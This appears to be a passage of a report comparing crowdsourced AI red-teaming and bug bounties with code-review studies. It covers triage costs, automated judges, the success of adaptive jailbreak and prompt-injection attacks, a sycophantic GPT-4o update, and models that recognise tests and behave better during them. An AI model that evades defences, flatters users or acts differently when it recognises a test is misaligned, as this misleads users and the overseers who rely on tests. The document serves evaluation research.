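Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true chance 72% of the time, but some misses were large enough to raise the average error to 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they make a model look safer than it is.

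A developer could apply this to a bounty by calculating how close each failed attempt came. Outsiders generally can't, because they would need the attempts and either the model's probabilities or a very large number of repeated trials. The forecast also assumes that later queries will come from the same mix as the test queries and that attackers won't adapt. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system used automated tools and were very persistent, so a forecast based on the bounty entrants' failures could easily have missed their attacks too.

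## Who checks the reports?

In the detection formulas, a flaw counts as found as soon as one person notices it. In practice, somebody else then has to triage the report, and most reports are rejected. Triage takes staff time, so a large crowd can be expensive even if nobody in it is paid.

### False alarms in code inspections

In the Lucent experiment, Porter and colleagues classified every issue recorded at the inspection meetings by what the code's author later did about it. Only 18% were true defects, which required the author to correct the program's behaviour or make it more efficient. Another 60% led only to changes in style or readability, and 22% led to no change.

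Reviewers had been even less accurate when working alone, with only 13% of the issues they wrote down in preparation turning out to be true defects. Teams then dropped about 26% of those issues in the meetings. If all the dropped issues were false alarms, the share of true defects would rise to about 18%. But Porter and colleagues only counted a reviewer's issue as a defect if it survived the meeting, so we can't tell from these figures how many real defects the teams threw out.

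Most of the style issues came from reviewers who disagreed about conventions. Some reviewers always reported style issues and others never did, but everybody reported a true defect when they saw one. The people who classified the criticisms had written the code themselves. They probably understood it best, but they had a conflict of interest. A company that triages reports about its own model has a similar conflict, and it may have to pay for each report it accepts.

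### What a bigger crowd costs to check

Daniel Stenberg, who leads the open-source data-transfer program curl, estimates in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that each report occupies three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total.

Suppose a model has 20 weaknesses and each participant has a 10% chance of finding each one. Each participant files ten reports, of which two are valid on average, and staff spend three hours checking each report. The last column of the table shows the extra hours per extra weakness found in each row.

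| Participants | Reports | Distinct weaknesses | Staff hours | Hours per extra weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 8.2 | 150 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 13.0 | 300 | 31 |
| 20 | 200 | 17.6 | 600 | 66 |
| 40 | 400 | 19.7 | 1,200 | 281 |

Doubling the crowd doubles the number of reports but not the number of new weaknesses. If learning about a weakness is worth 100 hours of staff time, the organiser should stop at 19 people. Going from 20 to 40 people would take 600 more hours of staff time and turn up about two more weaknesses, worth 200 hours. With 40 people, about 60 of the 80 valid reports would be duplicates.

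A larger crowd is worthwhile if checking takes less time. If each report took one hour to check instead of three, the limit would rise to 29 people. It would rise to 27 if participants filed two invalid reports each instead of eight. A developer who valued each weakness at 1,000 hours could justify 40 people even with slow checking. Real duplicates may be quicker to dismiss than assumed in the table, although staff still have to recognise them.

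### Software bounties and AI-written reports

Curl's bounty paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities between 2019 and mid-2025. But by July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine, and about 20% were what Stenberg calls AI slop, meaning worthless reports produced with AI.

In February 2026, the Linux news site LWN described several remedies Stenberg had tried. He asked reporters to declare whether they had used AI, but they stopped admitting it after three or four reports. Banned users could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough, and curl closed the bounty at the end of January 2026.

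According to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), slop was no longer a problem when curl returned to HackerOne in March, even though almost every report now involved AI. Reports arrived at about twice the 2025 rate, and 15% to 16% were confirmed vulnerabilities, a slightly higher share than before the slop began. Many others described real bugs that were not security flaws.

At those rates, for every 100 reports curl received in 2025, it would now receive 200. About 31 would be vulnerabilities, up from five, and 169 would not be, up from 95. The maintainers therefore had many more flaws to fix and more reports to reject, most of them now detailed and plausible. In an informal poll, people from more than 20 other projects, including Firefox and Python, reported the same trend.

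Duplicates were the main complaint at the Linux kernel project. In May 2026, Linus Torvalds, who leads its development, called its security mailing list "almost entirely unmanageable" because different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools, as TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports. The kernel's new documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026), says that most bugs sent to the security team were ordinary bugs wrongly labelled as security problems, and that several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day.

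Overlap is harder to interpret when everybody runs the same AI tool. Low overlap in the Chromium records suggested that many flaws remained, but with a shared tool, heavy overlap may only mean that the tool has found all the flaws it can detect. A capture-recapture estimate of the number of flaws would then be too low.

Curl's maintainers eventually stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July 2026. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes their relief at having time for other work, and their fear that a month of saved-up reports would arrive in August. But Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, counted only seven reports in the first week, one of them a confirmed low-severity vulnerability. A week later, Stenberg wrote that reports were still arriving slowly, though one was slop. Reporters may have lost interest during the break, or AI tools may have already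 found most of the vulnerabilities they could find in curl. Reports to Stenberg's other security teams had not slowed, so curl may be unusual.

### Making reporters do more of the checking

GitHub, which hosts software projects, said in a 2026 post that legitimate reports had increased, but that reports showing no real security impact had also risen sharply. It began to require a working demonstration of each attack, and replaced cash with branded merchandise for low-risk finds that led to a fix. It allowed AI tools as long as a person had verified the result.

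In July, GitHub (2026) split its bug bounty programme in two, citing a growing queue of reports. Anyone can still report to the public programme, but invited researchers now receive much more for the same bug.

| Severity | Public programme | Invited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more |

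The Hacker News calculates in *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026) that GitHub's public payouts fell by at least half at every level. To qualify for an invitation to the VIP tier, a researcher needs one critical finding, two high, four medium or seven low.

This rewards people with a proven record, which the Lucent results would support, but it makes new talent harder to discover. On HackerOne, researchers without a good enough record get up to four initial submissions. If each has a 15% chance of being valid, as at curl, about half of newcomers would use up all four without a valid report. The limit will probably keep out people who submit AI output in bulk, but also some whose fifth report would have been valid.

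OpenAI has instead raised its rewards. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that in November the company more than quadrupled, on average, the midpoint of its rewards for medium, high and critical flaws in its software. It also multiplies the reward for high-quality reports. OpenAI says a reliable demonstration helps its engineers develop a fix. GitHub and OpenAI have moved their basic rewards in opposite directions, but both now give reporters a reason to do more of the checking themselves.

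At curl, the problem was mostly false reports in 2025 and increasingly too many accurate ones in 2026. At Linux, many reports described real bugs that were already known or didn't belong on the security list. Paying less or demanding proof discourages false reports, but it does little when 20 people have each proved the same bug.

Whether a report counts as valid also depends on the programme's scope. GitHub generally rejects reports of attacks hidden in content that users chose to give an AI tool, because it considers users responsible for deciding to trust that content. Similar attacks won prizes in Gray Swan's March 2026 contest.

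### How judges assessed flaws in an open model

*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) describes an event at DEF CON in August 2024 where 495 people tested OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, together with a filter called WildGuard. Over two days they submitted 200 reports about the model's behaviour, and the organisers paid out $7,400.

Participants had to show that the model's behaviour contradicted its documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims the model couldn't meet. Judges asked whether the flaw was important, whether the evidence supported it, and whether it contradicted the documentation. They began with quick checks and gave a report a full review only if it passed them.

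The reviewers sent most reports back at the first stage. The most common reason was that the participant had shown only one example of a known kind of failure. A model's replies vary, and its developer expects some to be bad, so one bad reply doesn't show that the model performs worse than its documentation states.

Suppose the documentation claims that a filter stops 95% of harmful requests. Even if the claim is true, somebody who tries 20 unrelated requests has a 64% chance of getting at least one through, so reporting one success doesn't show that the claim is false. But if they choose 20 requests of one type in advance and six get through, the claim is probably wrong for that type, because at a 5% failure rate six or more would get through only about three times in 10,000.

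This argument only works if the judges can see the failed attempts too. At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't hide the attempts that contradicted their case. Spot checks still found several reports whose arguments didn't match their data.

The organisers soon found that a strict standard discouraged people. On the first day they added a $50 reward for interesting single examples and kept the $500 reward for evidence of a systematic failure. Participants could then mass-produce jailbreaks and collect $50 for each, so by the end of the day the organisers required jailbreaks to meet the $500 standard.

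One security engineer went through all these stages. He started with single jailbreaks, was frustrated when judges rejected them, earned some of the $50 rewards, and then learned to demonstrate broader failures. He earned $2,350 in total, almost a third of all the money paid. McGregor and colleagues think he would have given up without the small rewards. If so, a programme that pays only for finished proofs may lose people who could have learned to produce them.

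Another participant showed that OLMo readily gave legal advice, some of it wrong. In response, the organisers changed the documentation to say that the model was not meant for this. That resolved the contradiction, but the model could still give the same advice. Checking the reports also revealed that the organisers had connected the filter to the model in a more permissive way than they intended.

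Judging these reports took more varied knowledge than judging software bugs usually does. The panel consulted legal experts, and once had to work out whether a chemical formula described something dangerous. McGregor and colleagues suspect the panel coped partly because most participants were hackers with similar interests. A broader crowd would find more kinds of harm, so the organiser would need experts in more fields to check the reports.

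Developers may also be checking the same flaw separately, since somebody whose jailbreak works on several companies' models has to report it to each of them. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and found that their forms had from seven to 53 fields. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the exact model version and how the person accessed it. Most forms have a field for the model's name but not for these details. Longpre and colleagues built a form that can send one report to several organisations, which saves the reporter work, though each recipient still has to check the report.

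### How often automated judges are wrong

Nobody could read all 272,000 attempts in the March contest, so organisers rely on automated judges. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compared eight automated judges on the same 1,040 replies from two older Llama models. One researcher labelled the replies by hand and counted 48 successful attacks, a rate of 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. The automated judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%.

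All eight judges agreed on 928 of the replies, or 89%, but most of those were obvious failures. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes.

The judges even disagreed about which model was safer. OpenAI's moderation tool rated the newer Llama as more than twice as vulnerable as the older one, largely because it flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons. Another judge rated the newer model as less vulnerable because it missed many of that model's replies to requests for misinformation. The human labels showed almost no difference between the models, but they came from one person, so they are useful for comparison and can't be treated as the correct answers.

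*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automated judges with 6,642 human labels and finds that the judges do only slightly better than chance on average. People labelled only replies that a fifth automated judge had flagged as harmful. This left out the easy refusals, so the result shows how the judges handle difficult cases, not how often they are wrong overall.

Difficult cases matter most when an attacker can try many times. If a judge wrongly accepts one harmless reply in 1,000, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one false success. With 10,000 attempts, a false success is almost certain. *A Coin Flip for Safety* finds that attacks based on repeated sampling gain much of their apparent success this way.

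False successes also make up a larger share of reported successes when a model is robust. In the March contest, the judges accepted about 60 of the 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5. If they had wrongly accepted one in every 400 failed attempts, about half of those 60 would have been false. The true error rate was probably lower, because it is easier to verify that an agent sent an email than to decide whether a paragraph is dangerous.

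### When people disagree about harm

Human raters agree fairly well about extreme cases. In *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025), 17 people rated how harmful models' replies were on a five-point scale. The study measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.80 overall, but ranged from 0.82 for GPT-4o to 0.53 for Claude Sonnet 3.5.

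A low alpha can be misleading if harmful replies are rare. Suppose two people read 100 replies and each flags two different ones, with no overlap. They agree on 96 replies, yet alpha is about zero, because two people flagging at random would agree about as often. A model that refuses more than the others may have a lower alpha partly for this reason. For a bounty, though, the flagged replies are the ones that matter, and these two people agree on none of them.

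*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that raters most often split between "not at all harmful" and "mildly harmful", and almost never between opposite ends of the scale. Reviewers at Lucent similarly disagreed over which style issues were worth reporting.

The threshold for counting an attack as successful can change the results a great deal. Wan and colleagues found an attack success rate of 4.6% when they counted every reply that an automated judge scored at least 3 out of 5, and 1.3% when they counted only replies that scored 5.

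Raters can also agree for bad reasons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that harm ratings of equivalent requests could differ by 100 points depending on wording. It suggests that people without technical knowledge respond to alarming language because they can't assess the danger itself. Adding more of these raters would make the average steadier without making it more accurate.

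There is no standard way to choose raters. In interviews for *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), eight practitioners said they had people check results, from online crowdworkers to students and colleagues. An organiser could at least have two people judge each borderline report separately and publish how often they disagreed.

### When testers' unease didn't stop a launch

Strict standards of evidence can also lead staff to dismiss a real problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, that made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days.

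OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that before the launch, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. They hadn't identified sycophancy, and some were more worried about the model's tone and style. The model did well on the company's standard behaviour tests, but none of the pre-launch tests measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new version. OpenAI weighed these results against the testers' impressions and launched the model.

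The testers had noticed something real, but a report that a model feels slightly off would have failed the DEF CON panel's test of evidence too. The users' approval was also weak evidence that the model didn't have this flaw, since people often enjoy flattery. OpenAI thinks a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may have helped cause the problem. Through those ratings, a large crowd was in effect reviewing the model's behaviour and rewarding the flaw.

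OpenAI now calls the launch the wrong decision. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. That seems sensible, but in its account OpenAI doesn't say how often testers had felt uneasy about models that turned out to be fine. If testers usually feel uneasy about such models, blocking a launch every time would hold back many good ones. A less disruptive response would be to ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them, and delay the launch until other people had compared these with the old model's replies without knowing which model wrote which.

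## Where does the comparison with code break down?

The predictions from code review are based on studies of people reading a fixed text, where a defect stays in place until somebody repairs it. Models differ from code in at least seven relevant ways. Some make a crowd look better at finding flaws than it is, and others make it look worse.

### A model has no complete list of flaws

A code reviewer can read everything under review, typically about 300 lines in inspections at Lucent, but nobody can test a model on every possible prompt. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 possible 100-word prompts, although most would be nonsense. Ordinary programs also accept more inputs than anyone could try, but a programmer can check every case that reaches a line of code by reading that line. Red-teamers can't do the same with a model because it has no such line for a person to read.

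The rules for a model are also harder to settle than the specification of a program. In the six exercises that Feffer and colleagues compared, broad aims such as uncovering "harmful" behaviour were more common than specific ones. Developers can't foresee every risk, and they hoped that a vague brief would lead to varied attacks. But testers with little time sometimes kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce. When a rule is vague, the number of flaws also depends on who is judging. At DEF CON, the organisers resolved one report about OLMo by rewriting the model's documentation, without changing the model.

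A detection rate is a share of the total number of weaknesses, and a model may not have a finite total. Suppose everybody finds the easiest weakness, one person in four finds the next, one in nine the third, one in 16 the fourth, and so on without end. The table shows how many weaknesses crowds of different sizes would find on average.

| People | Distinct weaknesses found | One person's finds as a share of these |
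|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 100% |
| 100 | 17 | 10% |
| 400 | 35 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 177 | 1% |

Each newcomer still adds less than the one before, but the total never levels off. The organiser needs about four times as many people to find twice as many weaknesses. One person's share of the total falls from 10% to 1% as the crowd grows from 100 to 10,000, even though nobody has become less able. The prediction that one person finds a minority of the weaknesses is then almost certain to hold, but the size of that minority depends on the size of the crowd.

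Coverage in a contest reaches 100% once entrants have finished its list of forbidden behaviours, which hides this problem and makes the crowd look better.

### The same attack doesn't always work

If a reviewer points out that a program fails to check an input, anyone can confirm this by reading the code. A successful attack on a model is harder to confirm because the model may give different replies to the same prompt. Dziemian and colleagues retried 2,679 successful attacks from Gray Swan's hidden-text contest, choosing up to nine for each pair of model and behaviour. Many failed on the same model where they had first succeeded. On Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, at least half worked again, and some of the least robust models had similar rates.

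This is partly because entrants saw the model's reply before deciding whether to submit an attack, so they could submit the ones that had worked by chance. The organisers judged each submission only once and acknowledge that this may make the results unreliable.

The rerun rate contains information that the success rate doesn't. Suppose entrants try 1,000 different attacks once each and 30 succeed. The table shows three kinds of model that would produce this result.

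| How the 1,000 attacks behave | Succeed the first time | Of those, succeed again |
|---|---|---|
| 30 always work and 970 never do | 30 | 30 |
| 60 work half the time and 940 never do | 30 | 15 |
| All of them work 3% of the time | 30 | about 1 |

A rerun rate of 50% is consistent with the middle row, but also with a mixture of reliable and unreliable attacks. In the middle row, the crowd has also missed 30 attacks that failed only by chance.

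Extra people look more useful than they are when a model's outputs vary between tries. If two people try the same attack, and it works half the time, there is a 50% chance that exactly one of them succeeds. That person seems to have noticed something the other overlooked, even though both had the same idea and five tries would give either of them a 97% chance of success. The two people's finds also overlap less than their ideas do, so a capture-recapture estimate of the total number of flaws would be too high. The effect should be small in contests where people retry their best ideas many times, and larger in bounties that limit attempts.

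To avoid flukes, OpenAI's public bounty accepts a hijacking attack only if it works at least half the time. This makes triage easier, but it excludes an attack that works one time in 20, even though a criminal who could try it 100 times would almost certainly succeed at least once.

### Models share weaknesses

Two programs written by different companies rarely contain the same bug unless they share code, but the same attack often works on AI models from different companies. Dziemian and colleagues ran their selected attacks against all 13 models from the contest and two others. The results depended heavily on which model an attack had originally worked on.

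| Model the attacks first beat | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44% to 81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on weaker models |

Attacks that worked on Opus, the most robust model, worked on other models about as often as many attacks did when repeated on their original target. Attacks on Qwen, one of the weaker models, did not work on Opus.

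Dziemian and colleagues think that attacks on robust models exploit more basic weaknesses in how models follow instructions, but there are simpler explanations for why these attacks also work on weaker models. An attack that beats the hardest target will usually beat an easier one. Entrants could also have developed an attack on a weaker model and then reused it on Opus, in which case it was bound to work on both. In addition, only 44 of the selected attacks had beaten Opus, so the top row of the table depends on a small sample.

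Shared weaknesses make the crowd look better if an organiser adds up the finds for each model separately, because one discovery can count 13 times. They also weaken the prediction of diminishing returns, since each model added to a contest brings more successes without anybody having a new idea. But an organiser who looks at only one model will underestimate what the crowd has achieved, because the 44 attacks on Opus would also produce between 19 and 36 successes on each of the other models with no further searching.

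This asymmetry is a good reason to assign the best red-teamers to the most robust model available. It also means a developer can't learn much about a strong model from a contest on a weak one.

### A repair may not remove the flaw

Correcting a faulty line of code can remove a defect completely, but after a developer retrains a model or adds a filter to stop an attack, an attacker can still look for a variation that works. If the repair stops 99% of variations, an attacker who tries 200 independent ones has an 87% chance of getting through.

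*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to each one. Most of the papers introducing those defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. The table gives the success rates of adaptive automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | over 95% |
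| Training on known attacks | 96% to 100% |
| Filters | 71% to over 90% |
| Checks that the attacker isn't supposed to know about | 76% or more |

Only 2% of a fixed set of attacks had succeeded against one of the specially trained models, but 96% of the adaptive attacks did. Nasr and colleagues conclude that testing a defence on a fixed set gives a false sense of security.

They also held a contest with more than 500 participants, who found successful attacks on every defence they faced. The participants collectively succeeded in all of a selected set of scenarios, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. This is a good argument for including people, but it compares the best efforts of a large crowd with a single program, so it doesn't show that a typical entrant would have beaten the program.

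Nasr and colleagues deliberately made the tests hard for the defences. The attackers had large computing budgets, and some could see how confident a filter was that an input was dangerous. The researchers wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten, not how much effort that would take. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

There is also good evidence that retraining can protect a model against attacks its developer has not seen. Nasr and colleagues make an exception for training in which a program keeps generating new attacks as the model learns. In earlier research on image recognition, this kind of training produced real robustness, at least to the kinds of attack used in training.

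OpenAI does something similar with its own models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training Astra against an automated red-teaming agent, and reports several improvements over its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol:

- **Unfamiliar attackers.** Astra held up better against automated attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. OpenAI had kept these attackers out of training, and they were quite different from the ones it had used.
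- **Attacks from contests.** Gray Swan tried 1,810 attacks from its 2026 contests on both models. The estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.
- **Attacks like those in training.** The share of hidden-text attacks that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, so the failure rate fell about eighteenfold.

The result for unfamiliar attackers is the best evidence that the training generalised, because those attackers could adapt to Astra. In the Gray Swan test, people outside OpenAI had written the attacks for earlier models and couldn't revise them. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, so retraining may not explain all of the gains. The eighteenfold improvement is weaker evidence of generalisation, because the attacks came from the same kind of automated attacker that OpenAI trains against.

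Other developers also report progress. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark for prompt injection.

These findings are compatible with those of Nasr and colleagues. The trained models that failed in 2025 had learned from attacks collected or generated in advance, whereas OpenAI trained Astra against an active attacker. A developer who only adds reported jailbreaks to the training data should expect variations of them to keep working. Using the reports to build a better automated attacker, and then training against it, may block many attacks that nobody has reported.

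Imperfect repairs weaken the prediction of diminishing returns whenever an organiser repeats a contest. If entrants can revive old attacks with small changes, they will seem as productive as before even though the developer has made little progress. If retraining generalises well, one report may lead the developer to remove a whole family of flaws, and the crowd will seem to have achieved less than it did. Rerunning the earlier successful attacks would show whether the old repairs had held, and testing with a new group of attackers would show whether they had generalised.

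### Most red-teamers can't see inside the model

Code reviewers can follow a program's logic and spot a flaw without triggering it. Feffer and colleagues found that crowds could only send prompts to models and receive replies, while some experts also got versions without safety guardrails. Even with full access, nobody could read a model like a program, because its internals are mostly billions of numbers.

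Knowing how a defence works can still help a lot. One defence that Nasr and colleagues tested relied partly on secrecy. Their automated attacker beat it 76% of the time without knowing about it, and 95% with full knowledge of its design. They recommend telling human red-teamers about any defences in the system, so that a test doesn't depend on real attackers remaining ignorant of them.

Contest entrants sometimes know more than a real attacker would. In Gray Swan's hidden-text contest, they saw the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which harmful action to trigger. A criminal who hides text in a web page may not know what the agent is working on or which tools it has. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that the contest therefore overestimated how often single attacks of this kind would succeed in ordinary use.

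Detection rates from code review are a weaker guide to how individual red-teamers will perform, because code reviewers can see the flawed code while red-teamers see only the model's outputs. A red-teamer who can only ask questions will probably find a smaller share of hidden flaws than a reviewer finds in code, as the results for automated auditors suggested. For behaviours that the organiser has listed, however, red-teamers get immediate feedback, so a crowd seems likely to do better than detection rates from code would suggest.

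The prediction about tiredness is also weaker for red-teaming, because a red-teamer's successes confirm that they are on the right track, while someone who reads code for two hours gets no such confirmation. This may be why most participants in the South Korean study wanted to continue when their time was up. The findings about tired or hurried reviewers apply better to people reading model outputs in bulk than to people attacking a model.

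### A model may recognise a test

A program behaves differently during a test only if somebody has written it to do so. AI models can often distinguish a test from real use without being specifically trained to, and might behave better during the test as a result.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use in *EvalDetectBench*, using 413 transcripts from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model several questions about where a transcript came from and turned the answers into a score. They then calculated the chance that a random test would score as more test-like than a random piece of real use, which would be 0.5 for a model that was guessing. The models' results ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones.

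These scores show what models can do when somebody asks them directly. Li and colleagues did not measure how often models consider the question unprompted, or whether they act on the answer.

The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews studies on both sides. In one, researchers changed how strongly models internally represented being in a test, and the models' safety-related behaviour changed too, though not always in the same direction. In another, researchers inserted or removed remarks about being tested in models' written reasoning, and this had little or no effect on the models' answers. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites an experiment in which only five of 25 models showed a gap of more than 1% in how often they complied. *Evaluation Awareness Is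 Not One Capability* (2026) finds only a weak connection between recognising a test and behaving differently in it, but it examined behaviour in depth in only one model.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview suggest how much recognising a test could change a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of those tests, reports that the model showed internal signs of recognising a test in about 29% of audit scenarios. When researchers suppressed these signs, the model cooperated more with people trying to misuse it, but deception and attempts to gain power changed little. Even then, it misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without suppression.

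*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. Outsiders have few ways around a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers have altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users, but *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that this requires access to the model's internals.

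If models behave better when they recognise a test, a crowd will find fewer flaws than exist in real use and will seem less effective. More people won't help, because they all face the same well-behaved model. Suppose ten of a model's 30 flaws appear only when it doesn't recognise a test. A contest that it recognises as a test could then find at most 20 of them. The discoveries would level off in the usual way, and the organiser might conclude that the crowd had found nearly everything. Li and colleagues note that recognition could also have the opposite effect, if a model misbehaves because it thinks its actions have no consequences.

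This problem probably matters less for jailbreaks than for other flaws. A criminal's attempt to get dangerous instructions looks much like a contest entrant's, so a model that responds cautiously to one should respond cautiously to the other. The problem matters more for audits that simulate ordinary work to see whether the model does something wrong. Reports from real users avoid it because those conversations were not tests.

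### The reviewers are increasingly AI systems

Code review studies measured human reviewers, who differ in background and eventually get tired. Automated attackers don't get tired, so the prediction about time on task doesn't apply to them. How many flaws they find depends largely on how capable they are compared with their target.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested this with more than 600 pairs of attacking and target models. They removed the attackers' safety training, since it might have made them refuse to take part. Each attacker had up to 25 tries at each of 50 harmful requests, using four methods modelled on human red-teaming. More capable models were better attackers, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker.

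Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam that covers many academic subjects. If a is the attacker's score and t is the target's, both as shares of 1, the gap between them is:

gap = ln(a ÷ (1 − a)) − ln(t ÷ (1 − t))

They then predicted the attack success rate, s, from the gap:

ln(s ÷ (1 − s)) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79

To forecast how human red-teamers will do, they assumed that a person's ability is equivalent to a score of 89.8%. The formula gives these results:

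| Target's exam score | Predicted success rate for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

If this is right, contests in which nobody breaks the model will become less and less informative, because people will fail against models that a stronger attacker could still break. Human crowds will look worse every year, even if their members are just as skilled.

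The general trend is plausible, but the forecast about human attackers is weakly supported. An exam score is a crude measure of the ability to trick a model, and no people took part in the study. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that people, unlike the study's automated attackers, carry what they learn from one success to the next. Four early Llama models were also much harder to attack than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta had trained them.

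Contest data don't show the same pattern either. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness among the models in the hidden-text contest, and it could easily be chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a science exam, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. Which company trained a model seemed to matter more for robustness than how capable the model was.

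Panfilov and colleagues also found that an attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in subjects such as psychology than with its scores in science and engineering. The correlation doesn't show that psychological insight makes a better attacker, but if it does, that would help explain how a lawyer became the best performer on Gray Swan's platform.

### Do AI reviewers share blind spots?

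An organiser could run ten AI reviewers for less than the cost of one person, but they may all miss the same things. Most of the evidence comes from AI judges, which assess replies that already exist. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked judges to pick the better of two replies and compared their choices with trusted answers. They then used the correlation between the judges' errors, r, to calculate how many independent judges a panel of n was worth:

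independent judges = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if their errors are unrelated (r = 0), but as only one if they all make the same errors (r = 1).

| Panel | Judges | Error correlation | Worth in independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Six frontier models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Six frontier and five small open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

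The three leading models came from different companies and were right about 92% of the time, but they tended to be wrong on the same questions. At a correlation of 0.56, even 100 judges would provide less evidence than two independent ones. Adding weaker models brought in more independent evidence but did not always improve decisions. On these questions, a majority vote of the three leading models was right 93.3% of the time, compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel. The mixed panel did better on a second set of questions, about safety.

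Other studies also find that AI judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and that all nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would almost never happen if their errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. But Hossain and colleagues found that it made almost no difference whether leading models came from the same company or different ones, so simply buying from several suppliers may not help.

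Some of these shared errors may not be errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) finds that two different kinds of AI judge make mistakes on the same cases, but can't rule out that this is partly because the human raters disagreed. If people disagree about the right answer, several judges may all reasonably choose the one that the researchers marked wrong.

AI attackers might overlap less than AI judges, since each attack can lead the conversation somewhere new. But the duplicate bug reports that overwhelmed the Linux security list suggest that people who use the same tools often make the same discoveries. A contest with 500 entrants who all rely on one AI model may therefore contain far fewer than 500 independent searches. The number of attempts would then make the contest look better than it is, and its returns would diminish faster than a human crowd's.

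### What survives

The case for **combining different kinds of searcher** holds despite all seven differences. It requires only that some searchers notice what others miss, which can be true no matter how many inputs a model accepts or how unreliable its replies are. In the study by Nasr and colleagues, people succeeded in scenarios where an automated search had failed. Some human red-teamers will also miss attacks that a program would find.

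**Diminishing returns** should still appear when the same people keep attacking an unchanged model, provided the organiser counts distinct methods and checks that each one works again. But unlike in code review, a slowdown doesn't show that few flaws are left. The model may have endless flaws, or the remaining ones may appear only outside tests.

The prediction that **one person finds a minority** of the problems holds only in the sense that one person finds fewer than a larger and more varied group would. There is no reason to expect a specific figure such as 30% to carry over from code to models. The prediction that **performance falls with time on task** is the weakest of the three. It was already uncertain for code reviewers, and it may apply only to people who read large numbers of outputs, not to those who attack a model and can see when they have succeeded.
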